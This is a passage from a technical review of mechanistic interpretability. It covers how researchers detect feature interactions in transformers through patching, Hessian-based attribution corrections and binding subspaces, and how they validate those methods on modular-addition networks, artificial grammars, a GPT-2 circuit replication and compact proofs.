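Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND gate with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting either word, the head or the neuron removes the answer. In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron's clean activation brings the answer back, because that activation already reflects the clean words and the head's clean output. Restoring only the head does not. A successful restoration therefore doesn't mean that the restored component produces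 the answer by itself.

### One component and the rest of the model

In a real model, B is every route that doesn't pass through A. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of corrupting a component equals the effect of restoring it plus its interaction with these other routes. Every transformer component has such routes, because the residual stream carries information past it.

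They measured both effects for every attention head on several tasks and ranked the heads by each. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the "Mary and John" sentences described earlier, a task called *indirect object identification* (IOI), the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names. It was 0.509 with a corrupted prompt that differed more, and in GPT-2 Medium it fell to 0.15. With a correlation that low, the two experiments would produce quite different lists of important heads.

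Both patterns from the AND and OR examples occur in the GPT-2 circuit. "Backup name mover" heads have little effect when corrupted alone, because they mostly take over when the main name mover heads fail. Heads that detect repeated names have almost no effect when restored alone, because they depend on other heads being active. Ranking heads by either experiment alone would therefore leave out part of the circuit.

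This interaction takes only four runs per component to measure. It's weaker evidence than an interaction between two chosen features, though, because it doesn't identify what the component interacts with.

### Sorting connections into gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify connections between components by searching for a circuit twice, once by corrupting connections and once by restoring them. A connection found only by corrupting is part of an AND gate, one found only by restoring is part of an OR gate, and one found both ways is part of an "ADDER" gate, where the effects add.

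They then tested the labels by removing connections from GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They chose components that receive several connections of the same type and removed one or two of those connections at random, 30 times per component. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one changed the output little. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

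This experiment comes closer to a direct test of an interaction than most circuit studies do, because it includes joint removals. However, Chen and colleagues measured the change in output by KL divergence, which grows with the square of the change in the logits when that change is small. Two equal effects that add in the logits can therefore produce about four times the divergence of one. The experiment supports the sorting into gates better than it measures the size of any interaction.

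The gates also fit what researchers already knew about the IOI circuit. AND gates mostly joined components with different functions, while OR gates joined components with the same function, which makes sense if those components back each other up.

It is unclear how common each type of gate is. A search that examines connections one by one found nearly equal numbers of the three types, but a search that learns which connections to keep found many more ADDERs. The classification also requires the corrupting and restoring searches to return circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much larger, some additive connections are mislabeled. Chen and colleagues gave both circuits the same number of connections, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't guarantee correct labels.

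None of the three gates, on its own, describes a feature that reverses another's effect, as "not" does to sentiment.

### Interactions as second derivatives

A model with a thousand attention heads has about 500,000 pairs, too many for four runs each on many prompts. Derivatives offer a faster estimate. If a researcher changes several activations aᵢ by small amounts δᵢ, the second-order Taylor expansion of the output is

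F(a + δ) ≈ F(a) + Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where the last sum runs over pairs. The gradient gᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to activation i. H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ describe how each activation's own effect bends, and its off-diagonal entries Hᵢⱼ are the pairwise interactions.

The expansion is exact for F = a₁a₂. With both activations at 1, each gradient is 1 and H₁₂ is 1, so the expansion gives the correct change from removing both, −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. For ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) at the same point, the gradients are still 1, but all second derivatives are zero because the unit is above its threshold. The expansion gives a change of −2, while the true change is −1. A Hessian measured at one point can therefore miss an interaction entirely if the change crosses a threshold.

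Vaidvanathan and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging. For smooth functions, their interaction between a component and the rest of the model is exactly

δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in the output of the other routes, and H̄ is the Hessian averaged over all the intermediate points between the four runs. This is the vector version of the double integral above. It also explains why similar prompts give similar rankings: if both changes are small, the interaction is limited to the product of two small numbers and the curvature.

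### Correcting attribution patching

*Attribution patching* keeps only the gradient terms of the expansion. Researchers widely use it to search for circuits because it estimates the effect of patching every component from a single backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds the second-order term for each component, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is now the whole vector of changes in that component's activation.

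They compute the correction without writing out the full Hessian, which would be impractical. They take the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiate the result to get the *Hessian-vector product* Hδ, then take its dot product with δ to get the correction. For large changes, where one expansion isn't accurate enough, they divide the path from a to a + δ into K steps and apply the correction at each.

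They tested this on five model families, from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and measured the error against actual activation patching. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Facts" means completing factual statements.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
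| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Backward passes per head | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Five steps of the correction remove 82% of the error on IOI in Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubles the error, because the patch changes the activation too much for one expansion to be accurate. On factual statements, large errors remain even after five steps.

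Part of the remaining error seems to have a source other than the curvature that Zhang and Wang set out to correct. Integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient along the whole path, should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. But on the Pythia IOI task, its error rose from 17.3% with 10 steps to 18.5% with 35.

The main advantage of the single correction over integrated gradients is that it needs less compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the single correction. They also use the size of the correction relative to the gradient estimate to flag components that may have large errors. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components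 had errors that large.

Such errors can change which heads a circuit includes. In GPT-2 Small, a head that detects repeated names ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moves it up to 12th. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads would therefore miss it using attribution patching alone.

The curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network. When Zhang and Wang tried to predict it from the neuron's own activation function, the correlation was 0.04, and using that prediction as a correction produced errors above 750%. So a researcher can't tell from the neuron alone how its inputs interact in the model's output.

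If δ contains several features, the method's correction includes their interactions with one another only as a single sum. Zhang and Wang leave out the terms for pairs of different components, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, because they don't affect the ranking of single components. They say that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure these terms would grow with the square of the number of components. Fewer products may be enough, because a single product taken over all components at once, with only component j changed, contains j's cross terms with every other component. These could provide a list of candidate pairs for the four-run test.

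### Searching for what binds two words

Second derivatives can also help find interacting directions that nobody has identified in advance. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt study how a model that reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." keeps track of who has which job. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt suggested that each word's activation contains a part for its meaning and a *binding vector*, which is similar for words that belong together. These vectors span the *binding subspace*.

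The mixed derivative suits this search because binding is a relation between two activations. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector x to the activation for "Greg" and y to the activation for "nurse", then measures how strongly the model links the two. Changing one activation alone may strengthen or weaken the link, depending on the current value of the other. The part of the effect that requires both changes is approximately xᵀHy, where H is the matrix of mixed second derivatives. The pairs of directions that give the largest values are candidates for the binding subspace, and the researcher doesn't need to label them beforehand.

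Feng and colleagues developed a Hessian-based algorithm for finding the subspace and applied it to Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. They then checked that the subspace causally mediates binding, meaning that the model uses it to work out which words belong together. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) includes a similar check on Llama2-7B because, as with the XOR probes, the model might not use the information found.

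If binding works by matching, swapping the binding vectors of the two names should make the model call Greg a physicist, and so should swapping those of the two jobs. Swapping both should restore the original answer. If a correct answer counts as +1 and the reverse as −1, the result should be +1 with no swap, −1 with either swap alone and +1 with both, which gives an interaction of 4. Because this is a crossover interaction, no change of scale could remove it.

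Feng and colleagues also used the subspace to read whole statements from the activations. Probes identify names, countries, jobs and foods, and similarity within the binding subspace determines which ones go together. They trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. The probes scored within 10% of what the model scored when asked directly. This is good evidence that the subspace isn't an artefact of the templates, which is a concern for many circuits.

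### Prompts and unnatural activations

A patching experiment can reveal only components that respond to the difference between its two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can locate components that distinguish the two politicians, but not a component that detects political leaders in general, because that component is equally active in both. A feature present in both prompts can therefore be essential to a multiplicative interaction and still not appear in the results. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that results don't extend beyond the prompts in the experiment.

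The intervention may also create an activation that never occurs in normal use. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers activations from real prompts because earlier researchers argued that zeros and averages take the model too far from anything it normally computes. Real activations only partly solve this problem when a researcher changes two features, because each value may be common by itself while the combination never occurs.

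*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs an extreme case. Two entries of an activation vector are always equal, and the next layer's weights make them cancel, so in normal use they have no effect on the output. Both entries are 1 on one input and 3 on another. Copying only the second entry from the second run into the first produces 1 and 3, which don't cancel, so the output changes. The experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism that the model never uses. The paper describes this exact arrangement as unlikely in practical models. Still, a joint intervention is more convincing if the researcher can find real text where the same combination occurs and gives the same result.

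### Components that compensate

Backup heads cause a different problem, because removing one component changes what later ones do. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of the effect of a removed one. At that rate, removing a head that normally raises a logit by 1 lowers the logit by only 0.3. Removing only its backup has no effect, and removing both lowers the logit by the full 1. The four-run formula gives 1 − 1 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.7.

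That interaction is real, but it may arise because the backup head responds to what the first head wrote, rather than because a later layer combines the two heads' outputs. *Path patching* can separate these cases because it lets a change reach only one chosen component. If an interaction remains when both changes can reach only one neuron, it must arise in that neuron or after it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the interaction to find backups. It first removes the main components, then ranks the others by how much their effects grow. Each component's growth is the sum of its interactions with the removed set. The paper shows that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. On the IOI task, the method recovered the known backup heads, and the paper also applied it to eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

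### When several circuits fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic interpretability is *identifiable*, meaning that the evidence can single out one explanation. OR gates give a simple reason to doubt that it is. If either of two paths is enough to produce the answer, a circuit with only one of them still reproduces the behaviour, so a search that favours small circuits will keep one path more or less at random.

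Chen and colleagues saw this in practice when they ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the connections on which the resulting circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, pairs of circuits from one search method disagreed on about 90 more connections when the method only corrupted connections than when it also restored them. Doing both therefore removes some of the ambiguity, but it doesn't make the circuit reproduce the model's behaviour noticeably better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the practical case for their method.

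The choice of data adds further variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats circuit discovery as estimation from a sample. Researchers use a sample of prompts and corruptions to estimate each component's average importance over all relevant prompts. They then apply a cutoff, so a small change in one score can add a component to the circuit or remove it. According to the paper, researchers seldom report how uncertain the resulting circuit is.

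Circuit evidence is more statistical than it may appear, because a claim that a model uses a circuit for a task, and not just on one prompt, requires an average over prompts.

### Testing a circuit claim

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces formal tests of three expectations about circuits, namely that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour depends on the circuit rather than the rest of the model, and that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. The paper applies these tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand matched these expectations, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

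Passing all three tests wouldn't establish an interaction. Two heads whose effects simply add could form a circuit that preserves the behaviour, accounts for all of it and has no unnecessary parts. A test for an interaction has to include changing both features at once.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) also says that there is no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general. It suggests measuring how much variance a circuit explains, by analogy with R². That would make circuits easier to compare, but a rare interaction would again barely affect the score. The paper's other suggestion, methods for testing many hypotheses at once, is more directly useful here, because a researcher who screens 1,000 feature pairs at the usual 5% level should expect about 50 apparent interactions even if none exist.

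Two practices from other experimental sciences would address much of this. The first is to sample prompts at random from a defined population instead of choosing ones that work. Random sampling lets a researcher estimate how often an interaction fails in that population, which hand-picked prompts don't allow. For example, if the interaction has the expected sign on all of 30 randomly sampled prompts, the researcher can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 10% of the population.

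The second is to write down the prediction first, then run the experiment on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. If an attention score contains a product of two features, halving both activations should reduce that term to a quarter. Once the first feature is removed, removing the second should have no further effect on the term. The researcher could also predict that certain control pairs won't interact.

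Sampling prompts and predicting the results in advance can't distinguish two mechanisms that would produce the same result on every sampled prompt. The researcher needs an experiment in which the mechanisms would produce different results, such as setting the features to intermediate strengths to tell a product from a threshold.

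## Evidence from models whose mechanism is known

When a method tests whether two features in a large language model multiply, researchers usually have no independent way to check the result. They can check such results in small models trained on artificial tasks, because they chose the rule behind the task and can analyze the whole model.

### Addition that requires products

In modular addition on a clock face, 10 plus 3 is 1. A network can place each number n on a circle with coordinates cos(wn) and sin(wn). Here w = 2πk/P, where P is the number of positions on the clock and k, the *frequency*, is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles:

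cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Each product on the right combines a feature of a with a feature of b. If all pairs of numbers are equally common, every cosine and sine averages to zero, so the products are pure interactions and an additive formula explains none of the variance. The rare features and hidden main effects that cause much trouble in language don't arise here.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and only much later learned to add new ones, a delayed improvement called *grokking*. They concluded that the trained network uses the identity above at five frequencies. For each candidate answer c, it adds five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency w, which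 all reach their maximum at the correct answer.

Some of the evidence is statistical. The five terms explain 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance.

The weight matrix that maps neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. In interventions, keeping only the MLP activity along these directions halved the loss, while removing it made the network perform worse than random guessing.

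These experiments leave little doubt that the network depends on cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), but they don't show how it computes them. The fit to the neurons doesn't show this either. A ReLU neuron with input cos(wa) + cos(wb) doesn't multiply the two cosines, yet a quadratic formula of this kind explains nearly 99% of the variance in its output when the numbers are spread evenly around the circle.

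The attention heads provide better evidence of multiplication. In simplified form, with only the cosine terms, a head's attention weight on the first number is about ½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), and the second number gets the rest. If the head carries over each number's cosine, its output is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

Expanding the square gives the product cos(wa) cos(wb). Softmax could have disrupted this product, but replacing it with a linear approximation slightly improved the loss. Only two of the four heads work this way, each at its own frequency, and the other two mostly amplify the embeddings. The products for the remaining three frequencies must arise in the MLP, but Nanda and colleagues didn't explain how.

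Knowing the circuit also let the researchers follow its development. They removed the five frequencies from the logits at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, this loss rose while the ordinary training and test losses barely changed, so the network increasingly relied on the circuit long before its answers to new pairs improved. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. It also notes that these measures typically come from analysing the finished mechanism first, which makes them hard to use as advance warning.

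### The Clock and the Pizza

The same circular features can support an algorithm that doesn't multiply its inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the method above, which the paper calls the *Clock*. The other had constant attention, so its heads could only add information from the two numbers in fixed proportions, and it learned a method called the *Pizza*.

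The Pizza averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, at an angle of w(a + b)/2, and all pairs with the same sum share that line. The network then has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The two methods produce different logits at each frequency:

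Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. When the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, this distance is close to zero and the Pizza gives all the answers nearly the same score.

Zhong and colleagues used two main tests to distinguish the methods. *Gradient symmetricity* compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the two numbers' embeddings. A network that first adds the embeddings has the same gradient for both, whereas in a product the gradient for each factor depends on the other. *Distance irrelevance* is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is low if the logit depends mainly on that difference, as in the Pizza method.

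| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (Clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

The constant-attention network's high symmetricity is expected, because its design largely limits it to adding. The tests are more informative for networks that mix constant and ordinary attention, and Zhong and colleagues trained many such transformers with different proportions of each. Those with more ordinary attention tended towards the Clock, and the switch came at a higher proportion of ordinary attention in wider networks. Many networks used neither method, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

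A third test reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula explained 75%. This clearly favors the Pizza formula, but 75% is high for the wrong mechanism. Even if the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly, the best-scaled Clock formula would explain about 81% of the variance at one frequency, assuming the input numbers are spread evenly.

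### When the better fit is the wrong mechanism

Variance explained can also be higher for the wrong algorithm. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) compared the Clock and Pizza formulas with the logits of a constant-attention network of the Pizza type, without first isolating a circle. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula 86%.

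They traced the discrepancy to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, usually twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)). This term is positive for the correct answer where the Pizza's signal vanishes, so the total resembles the Clock. When they kept only the absolute-value part of the ReLU's contribution, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%. Which formula fit better therefore depended on which parts of the network the statistic covered, and explaining the reversal required an analysis of the mechanism.

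Yip and colleagues also worked out how the MLP doubles the angle. The neurons for one frequency approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The weights fit this account closely, since the angle in a neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights (R² above 0.99). Over all inputs, the sum of rectangles differed from the integral by only 3–5%.

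The network closely approximates a product of features even though no single neuron multiplies. A search for one neuron that computes cos(wa) cos(wb) would fail, and a test on the logits alone would suggest a multiplication that no component performs.

The account also applied beyond the network studied most closely. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starting points, every neuron's main input and output frequencies matched. For 82% of the frequencies in those networks, the approximation errors were all below 10%.

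### Grading interaction indices on artificial grammars

Modular addition tests whether an account of the mechanism is right, while artificial grammars allow a simpler test of whether the interaction indices pick out the right pairs of tokens. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to distinguish strings that follow a grammar from copies with one symbol changed. The networks reached 100% accuracy on both training and test strings, so they had presumably learned the rule. The paper reports results for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, but transformers gave similar results.

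In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random, so the only interaction that matters is between those two. In a harder language, Dyck-2, round and square brackets must nest correctly, and each opening bracket should interact with the one that closes it.

Jumelet and Zuidema ranked each symbol's interactions with all the others and recorded the position of its true partner. A score of 1 means that the partner always came first, and random rankings score about 0.5. They compared several methods:

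- *Group ablation* removes both symbols and records the total change in the output.
- The *Shapley interaction index* differs from the Shapley-Taylor index, which they also tested, in how it weights the backgrounds.
- *Integrated Hessians* averages second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input.
- *Archipelago* first sorts symbols into interacting groups, then measures the effect of keeping only one group.

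The table gives the Dyck-2 scores for four ways of replacing a removed bracket. The last column is from a later test on English sentences.

| Method | Zeros | Other bracket type | Drawn from valid strings | Drawn to fit the remaining brackets | English, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
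| Shapley-Taylor | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | – | 0.58 |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | – | – |

The choice of replacement mattered about as much as the choice of method. With zeros, the Shapley interaction index was barely better than random, but it was perfect when round brackets replaced square ones and vice versa. This swap works so well because changing one bracket of a matching pair makes the string invalid, and changing both makes it valid again. If valid counts as 1 and invalid as 0, the four-run formula gives an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. A vector of zeros isn't a bracket, so the network's response to it is weak evidence about the grammar.

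Swapping bracket types works because the researcher already knows the grammar, and English has no obvious equivalent swap. Sampling replacements that fit the remaining brackets worked almost as well without knowledge of the grammar, but it requires a good model of which symbols can occur together.

The best replacement also depended on the method. In the language with two identical symbols, group ablation and Integrated Hessians both scored 1.00 with replacements from valid strings. With replacements from invalid strings, they scored 0.53 and 0.31 respectively. Archipelago scored 0.24 with replacements from valid strings and 1.00 with replacements from invalid ones. The plain Hessian, which needs no replacement, scored 0.93 in this language but only 0.41 on Dyck-2.

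A perfect score doesn't mean a method measures interactions correctly. Group ablation never subtracts the two symbols' separate effects, so it would give a high value to a pair whose effects only add. It still matched the Shapley interaction index on Dyck-2 with swapped brackets. The test checks which pairs a method ranks highest, but not whether the values are the right size or whether the network multiplies anything.

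For English, Jumelet and Zuidema trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to judge whether sentences are acceptable. They then checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. Using zeros as replacements, which had worked poorly for brackets, gave some of the best scores. When they instead drew replacements jointly from a sample of text, group ablation's score fell to 0.49, no better than random.

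The change could mean that the best settings on brackets don't carry over to English, or that RoBERTa relies on grammatical links less than the test assumes. Jumelet and Zuidema can't tell which, because nobody knows RoBERTa's true interactions. They call this the *Attribution Generalisation problem*.

### Recovering a known circuit in GPT-2

A circuit in GPT-2 Small allows a similar check in a real language model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found a group of MLP neurons that together suppress years before the start of the war and promote later ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried to recover this mechanism with *cross-layer transcoders*, which predict the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers.

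Goodfire built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt, identified the features with the most influence on the ten most likely outputs, and varied the start year to see how each feature affected every possible end year. It found much of the structure it expected. Many features lay along the route from the year to the final position, and several of the most influential ones promoted late years and suppressed early ones. Goodfire also unexpectedly found features for whether a number is odd or even.

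The comparison itself is harder to find in these features. Whether the model should favour "62" depends on the start year, so "greater than" is an interaction between the start year and the end year. The feature with the strongest influence on "18" did not reflect this dependence, and promoted "62" even for a war that began in 1790.

A single feature's direct effect on an end year is its activation, which depends on the start year, times a fixed number for that end year. Changing the start year can therefore make the whole pattern of effects across end years stronger or weaker, but it can't move the point where suppression turns into promotion. The same is true of a single MLP neuron. The comparison between start and end years has to come from several features that are active for different start years.

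Goodfire found at least one feature of the right kind, which was active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promoted end years from about 10 to 30. Goodfire hypothesises that many similar features exist. A graph built for 1711 would leave out features inactive for that year, so a natural next step would be to repeat the search with other start years. One could also test whether such features make the comparison together by removing them as a group and checking whether the model begins to choose end years before the start year.

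Goodfire therefore recovered parts of the known circuit but did not show how those parts combine. The differences aren't necessarily evidence against the transcoders, because the earlier work had only partly reverse-engineered the mechanism, and neurons and transcoder features may divide the same computation differently.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

A *compact proof*, the kind that motivated the crosscoder metric, tests an explanation more strictly than an intervention does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation into a program that reads the model's weights and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still valid but usually low. A good explanation should give a higher bound, or the same bound with less computation.

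They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models have one attention head and no MLP. The head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. There are three broad ways to prove that a model works:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
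| Use the full explanation | 70.2% at best | about 2²¹ |

Splitting the model into its parts reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using the full explanation reduces the work by another factor of 16, but it lowers the guarantee much further because the explanation is only approximately true.

Part of that loss comes from an interaction the explanation leaves out. In these models, the attention score depends almost entirely on the number at the key position and hardly at all on the number at the query position. The largest component of the score matrix is about 620 times as large as the next, so keeping only this component would explain almost all the variance. But a proof has to allow for everything it leaves out combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated each underlying weight matrix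 separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Proofs of the same type gave higher guarantees in models where the largest component was more dominant.

Proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier groups had proposed different algorithms for the same kind of network. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed and used it to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, three times faster than by running every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. Mathematicians call combining rearrangements multiplication, but these networks, like the Pizza,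 do it without any unit that multiplies, because they add their two inputs before a ReLU.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. For feature interactions, a researcher could write one proof that assumes a product and another that assumes a threshold, then compare the guarantees. But a weak guarantee may result from a clumsy proof rather than a bad explanation. For the rectangles in the Pizza network, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error was below 48–70%, depending on the frequency, although the measured error was 3–5%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors at neighbouring neurons cancel.

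### From small models to large ones

The small cases are good at exposing mistakes, but much less informative about how often such mistakes occur in large models.

Modular addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can run every input, all combinations are equally common, and mathematics suggests which features to look for. None of this is true of a language model. Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work even though a single circuit solves the task, and that larger models use many circuits for harder tasks.

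We also can't infer from the small cases which mechanism a large model tends to use. Zhong and colleagues changed the algorithm a one-layer network learned by changing its attention and width. None of the modular-addition networks had a gated MLP, so they don't show whether a large model would multiply in one instead.

Gross and colleagues suspect that proofs face a more basic obstacle, which is that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. They suggest, as one alternative, replacing the worst case with an estimate of what typically happens, which would give up the proof's guarantee.
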